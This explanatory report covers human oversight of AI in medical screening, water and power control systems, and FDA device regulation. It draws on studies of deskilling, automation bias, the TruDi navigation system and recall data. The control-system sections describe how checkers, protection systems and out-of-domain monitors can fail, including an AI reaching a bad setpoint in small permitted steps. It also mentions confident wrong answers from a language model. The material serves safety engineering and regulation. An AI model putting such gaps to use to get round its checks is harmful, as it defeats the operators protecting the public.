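A supervisor who works with an AI system every day may get worse at the task the system performs. If so, the supervisor will catch fewer of its errors and be less able to take over when it breaks down.

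Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence. Its main quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI that highlights possible growths on the video raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomised trials, in which it rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after it had become routine. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News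 that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors.

After introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. If so, doctors could not have lowered the unassisted detection rate by saving the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas. But random assignment does not make these patients comparable with those seen before AI was introduced. Differences in the mix of patients, the season or something else at the centres could explain part of the drop.

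The study also cannot separate a loss of skill from a loss of effort. Doctors who are used to the AI might search less carefully when it is off, then recover quickly once it is removed permanently. Three months of data cannot show whether the effect lasts. The result does not cover trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

### Control rooms

All of these studies involved doctors, and in most of them the doctors judged one image or case at a time. A control-room operator watches a continuous process, so the medical figures do not show how many of a grid tool's errors an operator would catch.

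Decades of research on older kinds of automation, in fields including aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, led Gaube and colleagues to conclude that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They also applied their framework to air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. This clarified who was responsible for what, but they did not measure how many errors people caught.

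In 2021, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes before the plane went into a fatal dive. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin attributes their inattention to the system's usual reliability. A single crash cannot show how often pilots notice such a fault in time.

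The published accounts of grid tools, including Steiner's on Swissgrid's Optimizer, do not report how many bad recommendations operators accept either. A grid company could find out by repeating the mammography experiment in a training simulator. It would give operators a series of switching recommendations, some of which would overload a line, and count how many of the bad ones they accepted.

### Remedies

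Withholding the AI's answer until the person has made a judgement should prevent it from influencing that judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. The study did not test the same AI with its results visible, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from hiding them.

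This approach still requires two radiologists to read every image, so it saves none of the reading time that MASAI saved. The AI's answer can also sway people once they see it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then reconsidered with the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital could limit this by recording the first judgement and sending disagreements to someone else, as ScreenTrustCAD did.

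One of Htin's proposals is that a system should show uncertainty by clearly indicating when a case is unlike its training data. This could direct a supervisor's attention to the right cases, but only if the system's uncertainty is well founded. A language model that expresses high confidence in most of its wrong answers would direct attention away from them. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review tested an uncertainty display, but Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a prediction, such as a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered, can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right from wrong.

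*Seeding known errors* means slipping cases with a wrong AI answer into the normal workload and counting how many the staff catch. Without seeding, a hospital would wait a long time for enough errors to measure the catch rate. If 2 percent of patients have a disease and the AI misses 5 percent of them, it will miss one case per 1,000 patients on average, and the hospital may never learn of that miss. The hospital would need 50,000 patients to collect 50 misses. With 50 seeded errors, it could estimate the catch rate to within about 14 percentage points.

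Dratsch and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can be used to measure reliance on AI. It did not test whether planting errors regularly makes people more alert, and a hospital that did this would have to make sure that no planted error affected a patient's care. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the AI, which carries no such risk. But the disagreement rate alone cannot show whether the clinicians disagreed in the right cases.

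Occasional *practice without the tool* may not be enough to prevent a loss of skill. In the Polish study, doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and the detection rate in those procedures fell over three months. Practice with feedback, in which doctors learn what they missed, might do better, but the study did not test it. Htin would also have employers train staff on simulated failures of the AI. The trial of physicians with AI training suggests that classroom knowledge of the problem is not a reliable substitute for such training.

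*Sending only some cases to people* has the strongest evidence, because the MASAI trial tested a version of it. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The weakness is that a case the AI wrongly rates as low risk gets less human attention. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined how the AI scored cancers that screening had found. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1 percent of them a score of 10, so under the trial's rule the other 12.9 percent would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version reduced that share to 6.5 percent. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45 percent of interval cancers.

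In MASAI, the benefits seem to have made up for this weakness, since interval cancers did not increase by more than the accepted margin. The result does not cover systems in which no human reviews the cases the AI is confident about. In those systems, nobody would catch confident errors like the ones the language model Qwen made on medical questions.

### Do oversight rules protect patients or shift blame?

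Htin objects to oversight laws mainly because they require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects patterns that no human can see, a clinician cannot check its findings by looking at the same image, but may still be blamed for an error. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

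Htin would keep human oversight, but he would require deploying organisations to design the work around what people can do and developers to show that people can oversee their products. These are legal proposals, and he does not present evidence that they would reduce harm.

In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, which supports the case for oversight. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it could not show whether the team also beats the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer to testing both comparisons. On past mammograms from five British screening services, Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. Simulating the AI as a replacement for the second reader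 raised cancer detection by 17.7 percent and cut reading time by 32 percent. The simulation could not include automation bias, because the human readings were recorded before the AI's results existed.

In open-ended diagnosis, physicians working with an AI have done worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through six written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model is now old and the cases were few, but the physicians failed to benefit from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

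Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked area of a mammogram in moments, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain both results, though neither trial tested it. If Sánchez is right, Htin's objection probably applies more strongly to tools that state a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a complete switching plan, than to tools that show a person where to look.

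How regulators test for compliance will partly determine whether Article 14 does more than shift blame. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a radiologist has completed training and can override the AI. But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were free to reject every wrong suggestion, and even the most experienced group incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

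## Limiting what an AI can do in a control system

Some equipment changes too fast for a person to notice and correct an AI's mistake. Demand from a data centre, for example, can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to an AZoM article on work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Engineers therefore limit what the AI's commands can do, so that a wrong one causes little harm even if nobody catches it.

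### One command, from proposal to pump

Suppose the water utility from the earlier example lets an AI control the chlorine dose at its treatment works. Every five minutes the AI proposes a setpoint, which here is the target concentration of chlorine in the water leaving the works. The setpoint is usually 0.8 milligrams per litre, but one afternoon the AI proposes 2.5.

The proposal goes first to a *checker*, a conventional program with fixed rules. The checker accepts only targets between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and changes of at most 0.1 at a time. The proposal breaks both rules, so the checker rejects it and the target stays at 0.8.

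If the checker fails, an *independent protection system* can still stop the harm. It has its own sensor, wiring and logic, and it takes no instructions from the AI or the checker. When it measures more than 2 milligrams per litre, it stops the dosing pump and closes the valve to the town.

A *fallback controller* takes over when the AI stops responding or leaves its operating domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work and has been tested. The fallback adds a fixed amount of chlorine to every cubic metre of water. This wastes some chlorine, but engineers can predict what the controller will do.

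A grid can have the same four stages.

| Stage | Water works | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposal | Chlorine target | Output of a battery or power station |
| Conventional checker | Limits on the target and on each change | Calculation of whether any line would overload, including after the loss of one component |
| Independent protection | Trip on high chlorine | Relay that disconnects a faulty or overloaded line |
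| Fallback | Fixed dose per cubic metre | Conventional dispatch program, or the last schedule that staff approved |

Nuclear engineers call the use of successive barriers "defence in depth". The barriers work best when the equipment has a safe state to go to. The water works has one for a few hours, while the town draws on stored water. A grid often has none, because the power from a disconnected line moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

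### How each stage can fail

The checker passes any wrong command within its limits. If a storm muddies the river and the water needs 1.4 milligrams per litre, an AI that leaves the target at 0.6 breaks no rule. The AI can also reach a bad value in small steps. Raising the target by 0.1 every five minutes takes it from 0.8 to 1.5 in 35 minutes.

Bad sensor data can make every stage fail at once. Suppose the works has only one chlorine sensor, and dirt makes it read a third of the true value. The pump adds chlorine until the sensor reads 0.8, but the true concentration is then 2.4. The AI and the checker both receive a normal reading. A protection system that used the same sensor would not trip until the true concentration passed 6.

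A second sensor of the same type may get dirty at the same time as the first, so a different kind of measurement is safer. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 0.8 milligrams per litre should use about 400 grams of chlorine an hour. If the pump is using 1,200 grams an hour, something is wrong, even if the chlorine sensor's reading looks normal. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in seven countries, recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sources in this way, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that monitor or move physical equipment.

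A shared cause need not be common to do great damage. Suppose the checker and the protection system each fail to stop 1 in 100 dangerous commands. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 command in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, which is more than ten times as high.

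A checker can also be too strict. The AI at the water works issues 288 commands a day. If the checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, staff will face about 14 needless rejections a day. If a dangerous command comes once in 100 days, they will see about 1,440 needless rejections for each useful one. Sooner or later someone will widen the limits or switch the checker off to keep the plant running, and the plant will then lack that protection when a dangerous command comes. The utility can reduce this risk by logging every bypass, making each one expire after a set time, and treating frequent bypasses as evidence that the limits are wrong.

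The fallback controller takes over when conditions are unusual. If the AI has been running the plant close to its limits to save money, a simpler controller may be unable to keep it within them. The plant therefore has to run with enough margin for the fallback at all times, which gives up part of the AI's savings. Control can also switch repeatedly between the AI and the fallback if conditions stay near the edge of the operating domain, so engineers usually require a period of normal readings before the AI resumes. If the final fallback is manual operation, it depends on staff who may have had little recent practice.

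A much stronger checker is possible when engineers already know the right answer to every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The full system looks up its advice in a table too large for the computers on today's aircraft. The researchers trained a small neural network to reproduce the table, compared the two at every entry, and stored the entries the network got wrong in a second, much smaller table. The program checks this second table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The best networks were right for at least 97 percent of entries, and adding the second table corrected the rest.

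That guarantee covers only the listed entries, and aircraft encounter situations between them. It also depends on the original table being right. A grid operator could not copy the method directly, because nobody has a table of the best action for every state of a grid. A grid with only 100 lines, each in or out of service, has about 10³⁰ combinations, without counting variations in demand or weather.

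### Specifying the operating domain and detecting when the AI has left it

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating domain as a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and a set of relations between those parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts usually write both parts early in development. The ranges can be easy to state, but the relations are sometimes almost impossible to specify in advance.

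A domain that leaves out the relations between variables can allow a dangerous combination. Suppose the waterworks' domain allows flows of 200 to 800 cubic metres an hour and water temperatures of 2 to 22°C. A main bursts during a frost, and the flow rises to 780 with the water at 3°C. Both values are within range, so a range check passes them. But the AI learned from records in which flows that high occurred only in summer, and it has never dosed cold water at that flow rate.

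The method in the paper would flag the burst main because it builds the domain from past records. It first puts the parameters on comparable scales. Each record then gives a new situation a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. In simplified form, for a record at distance d,

score = exp(−d²/2)

To combine the scores, the method subtracts each one from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. If the two nearest records are at distances 1 and 2, their scores are 0.61 and 0.14 and the combined score is 0.66. If the nearest records to the burst main are at distances 4 and 5, its combined score is about 0.0003. A situation counts as outside the domain when its combined score is below a threshold.

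The researchers set the threshold with split conformal prediction, the same method that can be used to size a grid's reserve. The chosen rate here is the share of normal situations they are willing to exclude by mistake. At the water works, a rate of 1 percent would cause about three needless switches to the fallback every day. A lower rate would cause fewer, but the monitor would miss more situations that are outside the domain.

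Such a monitor can check only the parameters it receives. If the plant switches to a supplier whose chlorine is weaker, flow and temperature look normal while the AI's doses are wrong. The monitor also misses a faulty sensor that gives plausible readings. Conversely, a situation may be new but easy for the AI to handle.

Developers could instead train a neural network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and it might detect patterns that a distance formula misses. Christensen and colleagues excluded such detectors because each would need its own safety evidence and operating domain. They tested their formula on artificial data and one aviation case, so its performance in a power station or water works is unknown.

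Detection also helps only if the fallback is better than the AI under the new conditions. A simple temperature check could have flagged the cold of Winter Storm Elliott as outside PJM's training data, but switching to a simpler model trained on the same years would not have helped.

### What is in use and on trial

Most AI in control rooms gives advice. Software that acts by itself, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates balancing power, is the exception. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three AI deployments as moving from pilot to production. OATI sells software to grid companies, so this is a supplier's account of its own field.

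US national laboratories are testing tools that would do more of the operators' analysis. PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that combines machine learning with coded knowledge of how electricity flows. According to AZoM, it could help operators decide where to shut off power during a wildfire or how to keep power flowing in a hurricane. PNNL is testing it in its own operations centre, and it is not in routine use on a public grid.

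One argument for the project is that people cannot keep pace with data centres. Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, told AZoM that the tools should turn complex information into something people can use to make decisions. That could help an operator respond to a wildfire that develops over hours, but only automatic control and protection can handle a change in demand that is over in a fraction of a second.

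Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves) that engineers instruct in ordinary language. According to Q92.3's *Argonne's GridMind*, the agents coordinate several kinds of grid analysis and rely on proven tools for the results. This limits the language model, because a conventional program does the calculation and the model cannot simply invent the answer. The model could still set up the wrong study, for example by not accounting for a line that is out of service for repair. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI to support grid operators in real time, so more such tools are likely.

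Automatic control has gone further in buildings. According to RAND, commercial and industrial buildings have begun in recent years to use AI that adjusts heating and cooling without waiting for a person. RAND modelled the effect of these systems during one very cold week in Europe. In the model, the grid's reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by about 10 percent, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Nobody has confirmed these results on a working grid.

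The thermostat limits in a building restrict the harm a heating controller can do to the people inside, but they do not protect the grid if many buildings run the same software. Suppose a faulty update makes 20,000 buildings each draw an extra 100 kilowatts at once. Every building stays within its own limits, but demand rises by 2,000 megawatts, slightly more than the upward reserve in the earlier example.

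### RAND's simulations

RAND's warning about grids with many AI-equipped operators rests on a working paper. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated two kinds of operator. Power station operators decide how much to generate, and load aggregators decide how much consumption to take on. Each operator tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose when generation and consumption do not match.

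At each step, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice. The operator chooses an action a, which has payoff u(a), with probability

P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u(b)) over all available actions b

A higher T makes the best action more likely, but a poor one is always possible. The program also randomly disconnects some operators from the communication network, and those operators keep their previous choice.

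In the main test, AI-equipped operators could choose any possible amount of power, while the others could choose only amounts close to their current one. The researchers increased the number of AI-equipped operators in stages, from one to twelve of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each stage.

The researchers scored the whole grid on a scale where the best result is close to zero. With one AI-equipped operator of each kind, the grid approached that result slowly. With a few more, it reached that result quickly and stayed there, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this took three of each kind or six. With larger numbers, the grid improved even faster, but a growing share of the simulations then fell towards a much worse state, with a score of about −4.5 million. In the original model, where every operator had the full range of choices, no simulation that reached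 this state recovered.

In the model, an AI-equipped operator sometimes made a poor choice by chance, and because it could choose any amount, the mistake could be very large. The next operator to act often could not make up for it, because that operator might be of the wrong kind, be at its own limit, or make another mistake. Operators who could move only a little made small mistakes that others could correct. RAND's public article says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model does not include such confusion.

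When the researchers restricted the AI-equipped operators to small moves too, the collapses stopped. The grid settled at a score of about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but worse than the roughly −15,000 it reached with only a few unrestricted AI-equipped operators. The limit therefore also reduced performance, and the researchers think a somewhat wider one might have done better.

They also gave AI-equipped operators three other advantages, one at a time: acting more often, losing contact less often, and picking the best action more reliably. None of these caused a collapse. But the operators were apparently restricted to small moves in these tests, so the tests cannot show whether a more reliable AI could safely use the full range of moves.

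The paper has had no formal peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the published model that they adapted. Their simulation also does not include overloaded lines or spreading blackouts. The paper is best read as an example of how giving an AI a large range of action can make its rare mistakes more harmful. The researchers therefore advise restricting what an AI can choose, keeping people overseeing it, or using it where a mistake has little effect on the rest of the grid.

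### Rules for infrastructure

The December 2025 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners covers most of the stages in the chlorine example. It advises operators to set safe bounds for equipment, define when control should return to a system without AI, and ensure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends sending data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network. If an AI has no way to send commands, it cannot operate equipment directly, though its output can still mislead people.

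According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where a process moves that fast, a person's approval is a weak safeguard, and the system has to rely on automatic limits. All of the advice is voluntary. The agencies add that existing international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

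NERC writes North America's mandatory grid reliability standards. Its cybersecurity standards cover a computer if losing or misusing it would harm the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, whatever kind of software it runs. An AI that sends commands to large power stations could meet that test, while a tool that suggests tomorrow's switching plan probably would not. The standards require controls on access to covered computers and on changes to their software. These controls make tampering harder, but they do not show that a model's commands are right. Other NERC standards require certified operators in key control-room positions, which helps only if those operators can recognise bad advice.

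On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file within 60 days an inventory of every way they use AI, along with their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the filings to decide what further rules it needs.

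The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so both a demand forecast and a chatbot would count. Most of the uses known so far do not involve direct control. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, mapping, inspections and spotting equipment problems early. An inventory can show regulators whether any utility uses AI for direct control. To judge the safeguards, regulators would also need to know how often checkers reject commands and how often staff bypass the checkers.

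In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each system, the level of human oversight, and the outside suppliers involved.

The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure, though its main duties for infrastructure do not yet apply. Annex III of the Act, as passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or can endanger people or property if it fails. The Act's introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure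 or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to run, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

An AI that shuts down a pump when pressure is too high would fit both descriptions. The AI that sets the chlorine dose is harder to classify. Its failure could make people ill, but its purpose is to run the plant, and separate equipment provides the protection. A demand forecast is even less like the examples in the text, although a bad one can contribute to a blackout.

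EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Besides the human oversight that Article 14 requires, developers will have to show that their systems are accurate and robust. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not require an independent protection system with its own sensor.

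## How medical AI devices are approved, changed and monitored

Companies usually need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical AI that counts as a medical device in the United States. A water company, by contrast, can generally start using an AI controller without a regulator examining the software first.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed study, counts 331 authorisations in 2025. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 76.5 percent of the 1,430 devices on the agency's list of AI devices at the end of 2025. The list is incomplete, and it does not show how many hospitals use a device or whether patients benefit.

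### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which usually requires the developer to run clinical trials. Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through *510(k) clearance*.

Suppose a developer builds software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. To get 510(k) clearance, the developer picks a *predicate*, an earlier device legally on the market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the developer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and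 effective as the predicate. The predicate need not use AI. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the developer can use the *De Novo* route, and a device authorized this way can then serve as a predicate for others.

As evidence, the developer would typically report the software's sensitivity and specificity on several hundred stored scans labelled by specialists. The FDA can also ask for a study of how radiologists perform with the tool. It does not usually require a trial showing that patients with bleeds get treatment sooner or survive more often, so clearance does not replace local validation.

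Comparing each device with the previous one can also let performance decline over time. If the original bleed detector catches 95 percent of bleeds and reviewers allow each successor to be up to two percentage points worse than its predicate, the fourth successor could catch only 87 percent. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum performance standard for all devices of one type.

### Updating a cleared model

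A developer who changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. That discourages retraining, even when a model has drifted. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the developer get certain changes authorised in advance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised it to do so.

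A plan describes the permitted changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The bleed detector's plan might let the developer retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided the new version catches at least 90 percent of bleeds in a test set of 300 and raises no more false alarms than before. The developer could then release the new version without a new application. Extending the software to children, or to strokes caused by clots, would be a new use and would require a new application.

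A weak testing rule can let through a version that falls short of the plan's minimum. Suppose the plan requires a retrained version to catch at least 90 percent of bleeds in a test on 300 cases. A version that really catches 88 percent still has about a 16 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer produces five such versions and tests each on 300 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 59 percent. A sound plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the minimum.

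AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to use these plans more widely. They suit a developer's planned updates but do not detect when an unchanged model has begun to fail.

### What falls outside the FDA's review

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Broadly, excluded software works from ordinary medical information, does not analyse medical images or signals, and makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for each one. The bleed detector is a device because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's record, suggests a drug and cites the guideline behind the suggestion could be exempt.

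The last condition is the hardest to apply to machine learning, since a clinician who sees only a risk score cannot check how the model reached it. The FDA issued new guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that the guidance also describes cases where the agency may choose not to enforce the rules, and that one new feature or marketing claim can change a product's status.

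The regulatory status of models that a hospital builds for its own patients is unclear. Hospitals commonly use such models but rarely seek clearance for them. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be neither subject to the rules for commercial devices nor left unregulated.

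The FDA also does not review general-purpose chatbots, even though many people ask them for medical advice. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work and similar tasks.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices under the supervision of national authorities, and no central agency clears them. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment requires this assessment, and the developer must supply a clinical evaluation, which need not include a new trial. Hospitals may build devices for their own use under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The EU AI Act has a provision similar to the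 American change plans. Once the Act's duties for medical devices apply, a model that keeps learning will not need a new assessment for changes that its developer specified at the original one.

Great Britain has kept device rules based on older EU directives, which let developers self-certify some software that would now need outside assessment in the EU. It has also accepted devices with EU certification. The regulator, the MHRA, has said it will classify software more strictly. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale.

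### Reports of harm after release

The manufacturer of a device on the US market must tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Individual doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily.

An adverse event report records that something went wrong while a device was in use, often before anyone has investigated. It cannot establish that the device was the cause. The reports also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many problems went unreported or how many times people used the device without trouble.

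AI errors are especially easy to miss. If the bleed detector overlooks a bleed and leaves the scan at the back of the queue, the radiologist may find the bleed an hour later and never consider that the software missed it. Reuters found reports about dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly overlooked abnormal heartbeats and an ultrasound product that allegedly mislabelled parts of a fetus. In both cases, someone had evidence that contradicted the output.

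### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

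At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

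Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

The rise from 8 to 100 reports looks like strong evidence against the AI, but three things determine the number of reports:

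reports = procedures × problems per procedure × share of problems reported

Nobody has published the number of procedures or the share of problems reported. The following invented figures show two ways to get the same totals.

| | Procedures | Problems per 1,000 procedures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| After AI, system no worse | 50,000 | 4 | 50% | 100 |
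| After AI, system much worse | 10,000 | 50 | 20% | 100 |

In the second row, hospitals use the system five times as much and report problems more readily, but it is no more dangerous than before. In the third, problems are 12.5 times as common. The real figures could fall between these cases or outside them. Sales may have grown, and the lawsuits may have prompted reports of problems that staff would once have ignored. The periods also differ slightly in length, at about three years before the change and four after.

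Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The system already showed an instrument's position before it had AI, so a wrong position could come from the tracking equipment, or from a scan that staff had not lined up properly with the patient's head. But if the software mislabelled an artery, it could also mislead the surgeon about what the instrument was near.

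To compare the two periods fairly, investigators would need to know how many procedures used each software version, whether the surgeon had the AI features switched on, and how difficult the operations were. They would also need to count injuries from hospital records, so that changes in reporting did not affect the result. For each injury, engineers could replay the system's logs to check whether the system had displayed the anatomy and instrument position correctly, and run the old software on the same data to see whether it would have made the same error.

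Even good records might not quickly show whether serious injuries became more common after the change. If they occurred in 1 in 1,000 operations before it and 2 in 1,000 after it, investigators would need about 23,500 operations from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Device logs from a few dozen injuries could reveal a fault much sooner.

EU rules come closer to providing the missing figures. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must write periodic safety reports that include sales volumes, an estimate of how many people the device is used on and, where practicable, how often it is used. Most of these reports are not public, but a regulator can ask for them.

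### What the recall figures show

A recall in the United States can be a warning to users or a software correction, so a recalled product may stay on the market. In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, described by Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 percent came less than a year after authorisation. Reuters reports that the researchers found this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

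The 43 percent is a share of recalls. It does not measure how likely a device is to be recalled, and it depends heavily on how long the devices have been on sale. Suppose two groups of devices both have 2 recalls per 100 devices every year. If one group has been on sale for two years and the other for ten, half of the newer group's recalls so far occurred in the first year, compared with a tenth of the older group's. The newer group's share of early recalls is five times as high, even though both groups are equally safe.

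GigHz's figures imply that about 55 percent of AI device authorisations up to the end of 2025 came in the last three years of that period. Unless the researchers compared devices of similar age, the newness of AI devices could explain at least part of the gap. The 60 recalled devices also averaged three recalls each, so a few products with repeated problems could account for many of the early recalls. A company that monitors its software closely and corrects it often may also have more recalls than one that does not.

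A fairer test would match AI devices with non-AI devices of the same type and year of authorisation, then compare the share recalled within 12 months and the severity of the faults. About 78 recalls came within a year of authorisation, which supports the narrower conclusion that the evidence developers submitted beforehand often missed faults that soon appeared in use.

### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

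The FDA's usual tests are designed for devices with a limited range of inputs and outputs. A language model accepts almost any question and may give different answers to the same one. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper for consultation, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

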